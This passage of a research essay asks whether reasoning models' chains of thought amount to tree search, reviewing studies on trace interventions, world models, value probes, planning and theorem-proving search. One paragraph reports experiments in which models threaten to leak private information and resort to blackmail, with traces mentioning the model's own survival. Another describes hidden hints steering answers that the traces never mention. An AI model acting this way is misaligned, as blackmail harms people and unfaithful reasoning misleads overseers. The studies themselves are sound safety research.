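Calculations mattered most in the method that made the model answer at once. In the method that let it continue freely, the most important sentences were those that set a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked. Calculations have little effect there because the model would usually have done them anyway once it had chosen the plan.

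In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. Its chance of success fell over the next few sentences, then rose steeply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal instead. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 bits. The model identified the conflict with its first answer, rechecked both conversions, and found that the first 6 has only three binary digits (110). Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 would not have shown that the sentence mattered, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

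This looks a lot like tree search. The model took two routes from the same starting point, and the result of the second, some 30 sentences later, overturned the answer from the first. But this is a single trace, and Bogdan and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

The four-in-a-row experiment forced the model to answer immediately. If that method undervalues the sentences that set a direction in mathematics, it may also undervalue the deeper lines in a game.

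Another weakness of deletion is that an edited trace is often text the model would not have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in scenarios where models threaten to reveal private information. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage the threats, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they had written themselves or taken from other traces had almost no effect on the outcome. The effect was much larger when they sampled continuations from the model until it produced a sentence with the right meaning, and in some cases the threats stopped completely.

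A small effect after an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that the content doesn't matter. This criticism applies less to Chen and colleagues' results, because the same kind of edit had a large effect when they removed the chosen branch. But the differences between their last two rows are small enough that the criticism is still a concern.

A model may also write a deleted idea again later. Macar and colleagues resampled until the model no longer repeated the idea, and counted the attempts. Planning sentences were hard to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more than removing other types of sentence. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts and made almost no difference to whether the model resorted to blackmail, so a reason can be prominent in a trace without having much influence.

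### Recovering from damage

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, damaged traces on purpose and let the models carry on. They used nine open-weight models and 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve, along with smaller sets from science and logic. At five points in each trace, they made one of seven changes. They inserted a false fact, for example, or a wrong step, random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Then they sampled eight continuations and checked whether at least five were correct.

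The models nearly always recovered. Larger models did better, and damage did more harm near the beginning of a trace than near the end. In some settings, noise and misleading text made the traces more than 200% longer, apparently because the models were redoing the reasoning they had lost.

The models' recovery from this kind of damage may mean that no single step decides the answer. But a search should recover too, because it can evaluate a bad state, reject it and return to a good one. The results fit both explanations, especially as the models could already solve these problems. When the damage comes late in a trace, the text may also already contain the answer. And some of the damage may have been mild, since the paper's own example of a wrong step is a correct restatement of the problem.

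When another model paraphrased the trace without changing its content, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became rarer, the chains got shorter, and accuracy fell. This suggests that these expressions are more than a verbal habit and help start the checks that lead a model back to an earlier step, although the unfamiliar style of the paraphrase may also have lowered accuracy.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

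A trace is faithful if it mentions what actually led to the answer. Being faithful is different from affecting the answer, and a trace can do either without the other. Earlier researchers had shown that a hint in the question can change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues wanted to know how the hint does this.

The researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter R1 model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a certain answer, which was always wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint swayed the model, and for each one a trace that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with longer and longer openings of the trace.

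The more sentences Macar and colleagues kept, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The share of these answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly changes many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back, and the resulting text leads the model to the wrong answer.

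In these traces, the text did influence the answer, but a tree extracted from it would not show why the model chose that answer. The hint also changed how the models searched, and they wrote the token "Wait" 30% less often when the hint was present. Whether a model returned to an earlier step therefore depended partly on the professor's opinion, as well as on how well the current branch was going.

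## Do language models predict states and values well enough to search?

A model might ignore the deeper lines in its own trace because it predicts them badly. MuZero has one trained network to predict states and another to evaluate them. A language model would have to learn both abilities as by-products of training to predict text and reach correct answers.

### A board learned from lists of moves

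*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network given only the moves of Othello games learns to represent the board positions. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color, so one move can alter many squares.

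Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. Its input didn't include the board, the rules, or any indication of which squares are neighbors. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Another network was trained without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorized games can't explain.

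The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. This probe was a small neural network, so it might have computed the board from activations that only recorded the moves. But the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so training must have added most of the information.

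To test whether the network uses this board, they changed the activations until the probe reported a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

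Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the same board more simply, by whether each disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent rather than by its color. With these labels, a linear probe, which can do very little computing itself, read 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a single vector to the activations in each layer changed a disc's owner in the network's representation. The network also represents which discs each move flips, the kind of change a transition model has to predict.

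The network probably finds legal moves using both its internal board and simpler shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the board still changed the network's predictions in those positions, which suggests it was using the board there too.

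Othello-GPT tracks a game but doesn't look ahead: its internal board represents the position after the moves in its input. Written search needs roughly the same ability. Once a model has written down a candidate move, it can work out the resulting position as it would for a real move. But a reasoning trace is harder to follow than a game record, because it mixes moves from several branches and the model has to ignore moves it has taken back. Internal search would be harder still, because the model would have to update the board for a move that isn't in the text.

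### How errors add up

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets *k* steps in a row right with probability pᵏ. At 95% per step, a ten-step prediction is right about 60% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
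| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To compare two separate ten-step lines, a model must predict both correctly. If it predicts each step with 95% accuracy, the chance that it gets all twenty right is about 36%.

Accuracy depends heavily on training data. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on only about 140,000 games between expert players, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten legal moves in a row is 59%, compared with 99.9% for the version trained on 20 million random games.

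A probe's accuracy on whole positions can be much lower than its accuracy per square. If a probe classifies 99.6% of squares correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 77% of the time. The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to fall on the same boards.

The formula can also overstate the effect of errors over long sequences. Some errors don't matter for the decision, which is why MuZero's value-equivalent models can leave out so much. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. Othello-GPT must work out the board from the list of moves more directly than by applying them one at a time, which Nanda and colleagues point out would take as many layers as the game has moves. The model has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves. A mistake about one position therefore need not carry over to the next. A wrong entry is more dangerous in a trace that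 restates the position after every action, because the model may base everything after it on the mistake.

With the right training, a transformer can be accurate enough for a long search. The networks that Lehnert and colleagues trained on A∗ histories wrote thousands of tokens without a mistake on more than 90% of mazes. For a history of 2,000 tokens, that is about one error per 19,000 tokens. But those networks were trained on exact records of a single kind of problem, and reasoning models have no such records for most of the problems they are given.

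Compounding error is a poor explanation for the myopic play that Chen and colleagues found in four-in-a-row. The longest lines in those traces averaged fewer than two plies, so errors had little chance to accumulate. At 95% accuracy per step, a model would still have the right board after a move and a reply 90% of the time, which is hardly a reason to ignore the reply. Either the models lose track of the board much faster than that, or something else causes the myopic play, such as how they judge positions.

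### Can a model tell when a line is going well?

Researchers have found several signals in reasoning models' activations that resemble value estimates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut the traces of six open models into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They then trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of each chunk, whether the chunk's intermediate answer was correct.

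Each probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most probes scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and the best scored above 0.9. The probes could predict correctness to some extent before the model had written the answer. For one model, a probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was about 65% with only a tenth of the chunk available.

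A probe could score well at predicting whether an unfinished line will succeed just by detecting easy questions, because most lines succeed on easy questions and most fail on hard ones. Detecting difficulty wouldn't give a search a useful value estimate, since it has to rank states within the same problem.

The first result in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) has this weakness. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's final success, using later value estimates to correct earlier ones, as MuZero's training does in Atari. They then tested the probe on the question alone, before the model had written anything, so there was only a root and no branches to rank. Fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer were enough for the prediction, and the team calls these value neurons.

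Setting the value neurons in a single early layer to zero lowered a model's score on a mathematics test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37%, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference. Xu and colleagues also tested factual recall for one of the layers, and zeroing its value neurons hardly changed the result. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because some value neurons may just be neurons with unusually large activations. Removing those could disrupt any long calculation, whether or not the model uses them to estimate its progress.

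Their second result, which is more relevant to search, is that other neurons track how much the chance of success changes from one paragraph to the next. The team measured this change by having the model finish the trace many times from each point. In their two examples, one such neuron peaked when the model found a key step, and another dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares how well activations and visible text predict success in a looped model similar to the one Cui and Ye studied. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in traces that had not yet stated an answer, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple classifier given the question and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641. The activations therefore predicted success better than the words did,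 though the margin is uncertain because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

The cleanest test uses a puzzle in which a program can compute whether the target is still reachable from a given state. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* trained a very small network, with 3 million parameters, to write searches for a six-number version of Countdown, and checked this at each state. A searcher needs this information to decide, for example, whether to give up on 22 in the 24 game.

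Probes could read it from the activations. They could also predict whether the trace would end in a correct answer, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. The researchers then tried to improve the network's reasoning by pushing the activations in the direction that represented being on the right track. They tried directions from several methods, including one that optimized for correct answers, but none improved the reasoning consistently. The information is therefore in the network, but it may not guide the network's choices, at least not in the form the probes found.

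### What the signal does to backtracking

Steering has clearer effects on when a model stops. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines answer proposals in three 32-billion-parameter models. These are sentences in which the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. The next word was "wait", "but" or something similar at least half the time after a proposal in the middle of a trace, compared with about 2% of the time or less after the last proposal.

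At each proposal, the team inserted a prompt that had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the activations for high ratings and for low ratings and took the difference:

confidence direction = mean activation (high confidence) − mean activation (low confidence)

Adding this confidence vector just after a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. Although the confidence vector came from a different task, its effect was about as large as that of a vector the team had derived from the difference between final and earlier proposals.

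Continuously adding the vector from a proposal in the middle of the trace led the models to make about four fewer proposals and write about 1,300 fewer tokens. Continuously subtracting it led them to make almost five more proposals and write about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case.

So a confidence signal does influence whether a model backtracks. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. They saved up to 24% of the tokens, without lowering accuracy, by stopping traces as soon as their probe was confident enough. Both results make sense if models use the signal but keep checking longer than they need to.

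Much of this backtracking, however, stays on the same branch. In 84% to 89% of the traces Cheng and colleagues collected, the model proposed only one distinct answer, typically repeating it several times. In those traces, "wait" usually led to another check of the same answer. A model can do this with a single number for how sure it is, without keeping any alternatives.

### Rating one line or comparing several

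All these signals rate the line the model is currently following, which is enough for some searches. In the 24 game, for example, a depth-first search can follow a line until it looks hopeless and then go back, without comparing two values. But a player choosing a move in a game has to compare values, and so does a program like AlphaProof when it decides which branch to work on next.

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations can rank different continuations of the same trace. They stopped a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, at points where it was unsure of the next token, and took every token with a probability of at least 1%. For each one, they had the model finish the trace 128 times and counted the correct answers. The relative value of a token *t* after the text *x* is its success rate minus the average for all the candidates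 at that point:

Δv(x, t) = v(x, t) − mean of v(x, t′) over all candidates t′

Suppose three tokens lead to success rates of 60%, 52% and 50%. The average is 54%, so their relative values are +6, −2 and −4 percentage points. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the question's difficulty, which may have inflated the scores of other probes.

The remaining signal was weak. For pairs of tokens whose success rates differed by at least 8 points, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.587. The model's own token probabilities did little better than guessing, at 0.509. On average, the token the probe ranked highest had a success rate 3.2 points below that of the best candidate, compared with 3.6 points for a random choice.

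Some of this weakness may come from noise in the measurements. With 128 attempts and a success rate near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so chance alone could produce the average gap of 7.3 points between the best and worst candidates. If much of the measured ranking of tokens is noise, no probe could predict it well.

Yang and colleagues also let a probe choose the tokens, up to 64 times per trace. On 100 new problems, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points. Choosing at random from the same candidates gave 51.8%.

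This shows that a separate program could get some value estimates from the model, but not that the model compares the options itself. The team added each candidate token to the text and read its value from the resulting activations. In ordinary use, the model adds only the token it has sampled, so it never computes those activations for the other tokens. It would have to compare the options before the choice, in the activations for the text so far.

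### Planning a word in advance

One experiment does show a language model preparing for a word it has not yet written. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before Haiku began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers can link to a word or concept. Haiku normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes this result and tests another model on the same task.

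Two possible endings were therefore present at once, and one of them influenced the line leading up to it. This is partial evidence of the first mark of tree search, representing alternatives. But it doesn't show that Haiku worked out a line for each ending and picked the better one. It may have used whichever word was more strongly active.

Nainani and colleagues set two conditions for calling such a case planning:

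1. **Future-token encoding.** A feature that is active now promotes a specific token that the model writes later.
2. **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the later token no longer appears.

The researchers call it improvisation if the feature takes effect only just before its token. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

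They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Given the same couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both conditions. The model seems to have found the rhyme at the last moment from cues about sound and meaning.

The team also examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached no verdict on the other 36. In one of the 13, the program had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote the 1. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early without specifying how to sort.

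An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It could still plan, but it sometimes planned towards the wrong token. When it had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20, ...), it had features for "2" and a minus sign, and wrote 1 + 2(n − 1). With the minus feature suppressed, it wrote the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6.

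Nainani and colleagues describe this as two competing plans. But the wrong formula contains a 2 as well as a minus sign, so both features may have belonged to the same plan. Even if two plans did compete, the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted the result of each and compared them.

Storing one future word is much simpler than comparing branches. It gives the model a target to write towards, and a trained policy can supply that target directly. Neither Haiku nor Gemma-2-2B is a reasoning model, so these results also provide little evidence about what happens in a long trace. The test by Nainani and colleagues detects only tokens that end up in the output, so it would miss most of a tree search, including any alternative that the model considered and rejected without writing it down.

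## Does an explicit search program beat a single chain of thought?

If a chain of thought already does what a tree search does, adding a search program should help little when both use the same amount of compute. Researchers can test this by comparing scores, without reading activations. But the test is indirect, because if the program doesn't help, the model may already be searching, or its policy may be good enough without search. Similarly, a search program wouldn't help a coin player who works through every line mentally, or one who knows the rule about multiples of three.

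A gain is ambiguous too. The program may help because the model searches badly on its own, for example by losing track of its branches, or it may just give the model more attempts. If a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is 96%, even if none of them involves search.

It is also hard to compare systems at equal compute. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two theorem-proving systems, Goedel-Architect and AxProverBase. The published results for both are for a single "attempt", but one attempt can include up to 16 revisions of the proof plan in Goedel-Architect and 50 rounds of work in AxProverBase. *h1* compares costs in dollars instead, which is fairer, although the price of a token is only a rough guide to the compute behind it.

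### Chess with the tree outside the text and inside it

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, gave the same model both kinds of search. (What they call "internal search" is written search in the sense used here, because the model writes out the tree.)

MAV is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained only on board games in text form. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each and names the best one. Given a position and a move, it writes the position that follows. So it supplies the policy, the value estimates and the transition model. In chess, its predicted positions were correct at least 99.6% of the time, even on random boards that never occur in real games.

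In the external search, an MCTS program calls MAV at every new node, much as in MuZero, except that the predicted states are readable boards. The program discards a node if MAV's output breaks the required format.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Beyond 100 simulations, each doubling added about 50 rating points on average. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings of the versions with search are inaccurate, because the scale comes from blitz games and these versions are too slow for blitz. Still, the versions with search consistently beat the one without it, so a search program can improve a network that already plays very well on its own.

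For the written search, the team fine-tuned MAV on game trees in text form, with evaluations from the chess program Stockfish. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth, and the model writes the tree one branch at a time, backs up the values and names a move in a single output. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After following its three top-rated moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its trees had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better with larger trees.

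In that example, the written tree has all five marks of tree search. But the model had learned from finished trees, which are not in the training data of reasoning models trained on final answers.

The experiment also doesn't show which kind of search makes better use of compute. The largest written trees tested had a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, or at most 21 positions including the root, while the smallest external search ran 100 simulations. The team also ended the written-search games once one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

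### Why DeepSeek gave up on MCTS

General reasoning lacks two advantages of chess, where a player has only a few dozen moves to choose from and Stockfish can supply accurate values for training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the laboratory's own account of its model, explains how the team tried MCTS and why it failed. They had the model break its answers into smaller parts so that a program could explore alternatives for each part, guided by a pretrained value model. They then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle, as in AlphaZero.

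The first difficulty was the number of possible continuations. Go has at most 362 options per turn, so there are no more than about 131,000 sequences of two moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion sequences of two tokens, and a step in an argument is usually much longer than that. The team limited how far the search could extend each node. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts in a history of the project that this limit could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a line of reasoning that looks better than its neighbors although a much better one exists elsewhere.

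The second difficulty was training a value model that could judge individual steps. The value model guides every step, so the quality of the text depends on it. AlphaGo kept improving because its value model kept improving. Without a similar improvement, the team's cycle of search and training stalled.

The value model looks like the bigger obstacle. AlphaProof also handles an unlimited number of actions, but Lean rejects illegal steps, and its value estimate has a clear target, the number of tactics remaining. A partial argument in English has no comparable measure of progress. Yang and colleagues trained probes to rank different continuations of the same trace, and the probes did only slightly better than chance.

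According to the same account, MCTS can improve a model's answers when paired with a pretrained value model. DeepSeek failed at the more ambitious goal of making the model improve repeatedly by learning from its own searches, so the failure doesn't show that R1's chain of thought made a search program redundant.

### Tree search during training

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning steps by checking final answers, so it needs no separate value model. For each hard mathematics question, the program builds a tree of reasoning steps, with the language model proposing several next steps at a node. A line of reasoning that ends in the correct answer scores +1, and any other line scores −1. The program passes the score back up the line and gives less of it to earlier steps. If a correct line ends at its fifth node, the four before it receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When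 every line fails, the program picks the one in which the model was most confident.

Training then reinforces or discourages each step according to how far its value is above or below the tree's average result. This is more informative than R1's training, which assigns one number to a whole attempt.

The team applied the method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They compared it with simply continuing the ordinary training, using the average score on six mathematics benchmarks:

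| Further training | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| With tree search, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

Tree search did better than ordinary training in a rare comparison at matched compute. With about 330 GPU hours each, tree search added 1.25 percentage points and ordinary training added 0.08.

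The gain is small, though, and it depended on specific design choices. A first version with a simpler rule for updating values lowered the model's score to 60.27%. Learning from a random wrong line instead of the most confident one gave 62.09%, about the same as longer ordinary training. The team compared these variants on the same six benchmarks in the table, so part of the gain may come from picking the best variant.

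The trained model answers with a single chain of thought and no search program. As in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero, the search helps because the network learns from it. The result suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning misses useful branches, but it does not show whether the trained model searches when it answers.

### From proof trees to whole proofs

Several of the strongest formal provers no longer use tree search. This is surprising because Lean makes the transitions exact, which should make formal proof better suited to tree search than any other kind of reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used MCTS with a language model proposing the steps, according to *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's report on its own prover. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 instead writes a whole proof after a chain of thought.

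BFS-Prover keeps a tree of Lean states but explores it by best-first search, like the external program in Kang and colleagues' comparison. According to Kripner and Straka, its developers argue that this simpler method can beat MCTS when the policy is a large pretrained model and there is no trained value network. That is plausible, because MCTS averages value estimates and has little to average without a value network. The argument doesn't extend to AlphaProof, which has a value network.

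Kripner and Straka also collect results on miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate problems:

| Prover | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | MCTS with a trained value estimate | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | Best-first search | 72.95% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | Best-first search | 86.1% |
| The same, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | Best-first search and a plan | 95.1% |
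| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs, with heavy use of Lean's feedback | 99.6% |

The whole-proof systems did well, but the table doesn't compare search methods fairly. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch, while BFS-Prover started from a pretrained language model, and the reported budgets leave out that pretraining. The number of attempts per problem also varies. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with a small model can compete with a large language model at equal compute.

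A whole-proof prover also has a practical advantage unrelated to how well it searches, which is that developers can use a new language model as soon as it appears. A prover like AlphaProof needs specially prepared training data and a close connection to Lean before it can run.

### Gold medals with and without a search program

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems with and without an explicit search program reached the gold-medal standard. Aristotle, which uses explicit search, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems. Its search is a variant of MCTS that merges equivalent states, so the tree becomes a graph. A single language model provides both the policy and the value estimates.

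Aristotle combines a search program with chains of thought. At every node, its model writes a hidden chain of thought before each action, and the maximum length of this chain varies with the situation. The search program treats the resulting Lean code as one action in the graph.

Harmonic's team also included the path from the root in the prompt. The current Lean state is enough in principle, but including the path made the model less likely to repeat earlier steps. Kang and colleagues saw a similar advantage in written search.

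Aristotle's medal does not show how much its graph search achieved alone, because several other components contributed. A second system drafted proofs in ordinary language, broke them into lemmas for the search to prove, and revised the list when some failed. Aristotle also retrained itself on its own attempts, and a separate program handled geometry.

Two other systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI also solved five problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Former medalists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved the same score, which the organizers certified.

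The equal scores show that a Lean-based search program was not necessary for gold in 2025. A year earlier, AlphaProof needed days of training on each problem it solved. But a six-problem contest is a coarse measure, and nobody held compute equal, so the tie doesn't mean the methods are equally efficient.

### Several chains at once

A proof in ordinary language may come from more than one chain of thought. Google DeepMind says Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. The preview of OpenAI's o3 probably also used many separate chains.

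In its simplest form, parallel sampling is an external search one step deep. The question is the root, each complete chain is one action, and something outside the chains picks the answer at the end. The program does not evaluate unfinished chains or return to a point in the middle of one. A program that kept the best unfinished chains and branched from them would search deeper, but it would need value estimates like those DeepSeek had trouble with.

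Choosing among the sampled answers is the weak point. With a proof checker, one correct chain is enough, but a majority vote needs the correct answer to be the most common one. Suppose 40% of the chains reach the correct answer. If the rest are spread over many wrong answers, a vote over many chains will almost certainly pick the correct one. But if 45% of the chains agree on the same wrong answer, the vote will almost certainly pick that answer, and sampling more chains makes this error more likely.

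A system such as Deep Think can therefore beat a single chain by the same model without any deeper search. A search program has to beat the same number of independent chains, not just one, before the gain can be attributed to its tree.

### Open problems and a simple loop

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this sort on research problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. In their framework, AlphaProof Nexus, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs in Lean. The Google DeepMind team built a basic agent, a full agent and two in between.

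In the basic agent, several copies of the model work independently. Each edits a Lean file, reads the error messages and tries again, and at the end of a session it leaves notes for the next one. The full agent also lets the model call AlphaProof to fill gaps in a proof, and it adds a search program whose nodes are whole drafts. All the copies share a database of unfinished drafts. A cheaper model ranks these against each other, which gives each a rating like a chess player's. The agent then chooses which drafts to continue from using a formula closely related to MuZero's selection rule.

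The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The team then ran the basic agent on those nine, and it solved them all but cost more on the harder ones.

The team tested the basic agent only on problems the full agent had solved. This favored the full agent, since the results would leave out any problem that only the basic agent could solve. The search program made the hardest proofs cheaper, but none of the proofs in the test required it.

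The ratings may have been part of the problem. The team examined the highest-rated drafts for a sample of unsolved problems and found that many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Others relied on "known" results that did not exist. The search had given high ratings to drafts that made little real progress, much as a poor value estimate misdirects a tree search.

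Moalla and colleagues went further with h1, their own simple loop. One model edits a Lean file until it submits a proof or reaches a limit on the number of turns. If an outside checker rejects the proof, a model summarizes what has worked and what has failed, and the prover continues from that summary in a fresh context. The loop prescribes no plan and keeps no tree. They tested it on five of the open Erdős problems with the model that AlphaProof Nexus uses:

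| System | Success rate | Mean cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full AlphaProof Nexus | 76% | $317 |
| Basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The table leaves out a sixth problem, Erdős problem 125, because h1 never solved it. All 16 of its attempts ended with Lean running out of time. The full agent did better on this problem than either of the simpler ones, so leaving it out makes the loop look better by comparison.

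Results on larger benchmarks support the same conclusion. On 672 problems from the Putnam competition, h1 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which assigns separate agents to the lemmas of a planned proof, used the same model and solved 597 with four attempts, at about $1.47 per problem. MerLean, another system with a prescribed workflow, was an exception. It solved 10 of 23 graduate-level theorems with Claude Opus 4.7, while h1 solved 9, but MerLean spent $118 per solved theorem and h1 spent $44.

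In the one comparison that includes AlphaProof, it solved 50 of 100 formalized research conjectures whose solutions are known. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 matched that for less than about $0.30 per problem and solved 64 at $4.89 per problem. But DeepSeek V4 Flash is newer than AlphaProof, and its training data may have included some of the solutions, so the comparison is better evidence about progress in models than about tree search.

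Results on the 2025 Putnam competition depended heavily on the model. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Numina-Lean-Agent, which combines several language models, solved all 12 problems. For the hardest one, its developers switched to a special procedure that divided the work among subagents, with a budget of $1,000. h1 also solved all 12 with GPT-5.2, at a cost of $81.52 for that problem, but it solved only seven with Opus 4.5, Numina's main model.

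Two simple loops can also differ more in performance than a loop and a search program do. With the same model and budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. Neither prescribes a tree search. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 makes small edits and checks each one. Anyone who compared a search program only with AxProverBase would greatly overestimate what search contributes.

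### What the program adds to the chain

These results count against elaborate search programs, but they don't show that a bare chain of thought is enough. In h1, a program outside the model checks the proofs, keeps the model working and manages its memory. Moalla and colleagues measured the effect of some of this by testing Claude Opus 4.8 on FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems. The model solved 63 in Claude Code, a general programming tool, 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. In Claude Code, the model could stop without submitting its proof or give up after a rejection, whereas h1 starts another round.

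Liu gives similar examples for proofs in ordinary language, where no Lean checker is available. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups. Rethlas, a loop in which one agent writes proofs and another looks for errors, found a correct proof in 44 minutes using GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance. It succeeded in 20 hours as part of Pharos, a system of several agents. These are selected successes of systems Liu helped develop, and the systems probably used far more compute than the models alone.

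Extra compute can still help more in the chain itself than in the loop around it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro set to low reasoning effort, h1 solved 89 of 100 Putnam problems at $20.63 each. At high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each, because the model reasoned longer before each step and needed far fewer checks by Lean. We would expect this result if the chain can try and reject some alternatives itself, though better first guesses would have the same effect.

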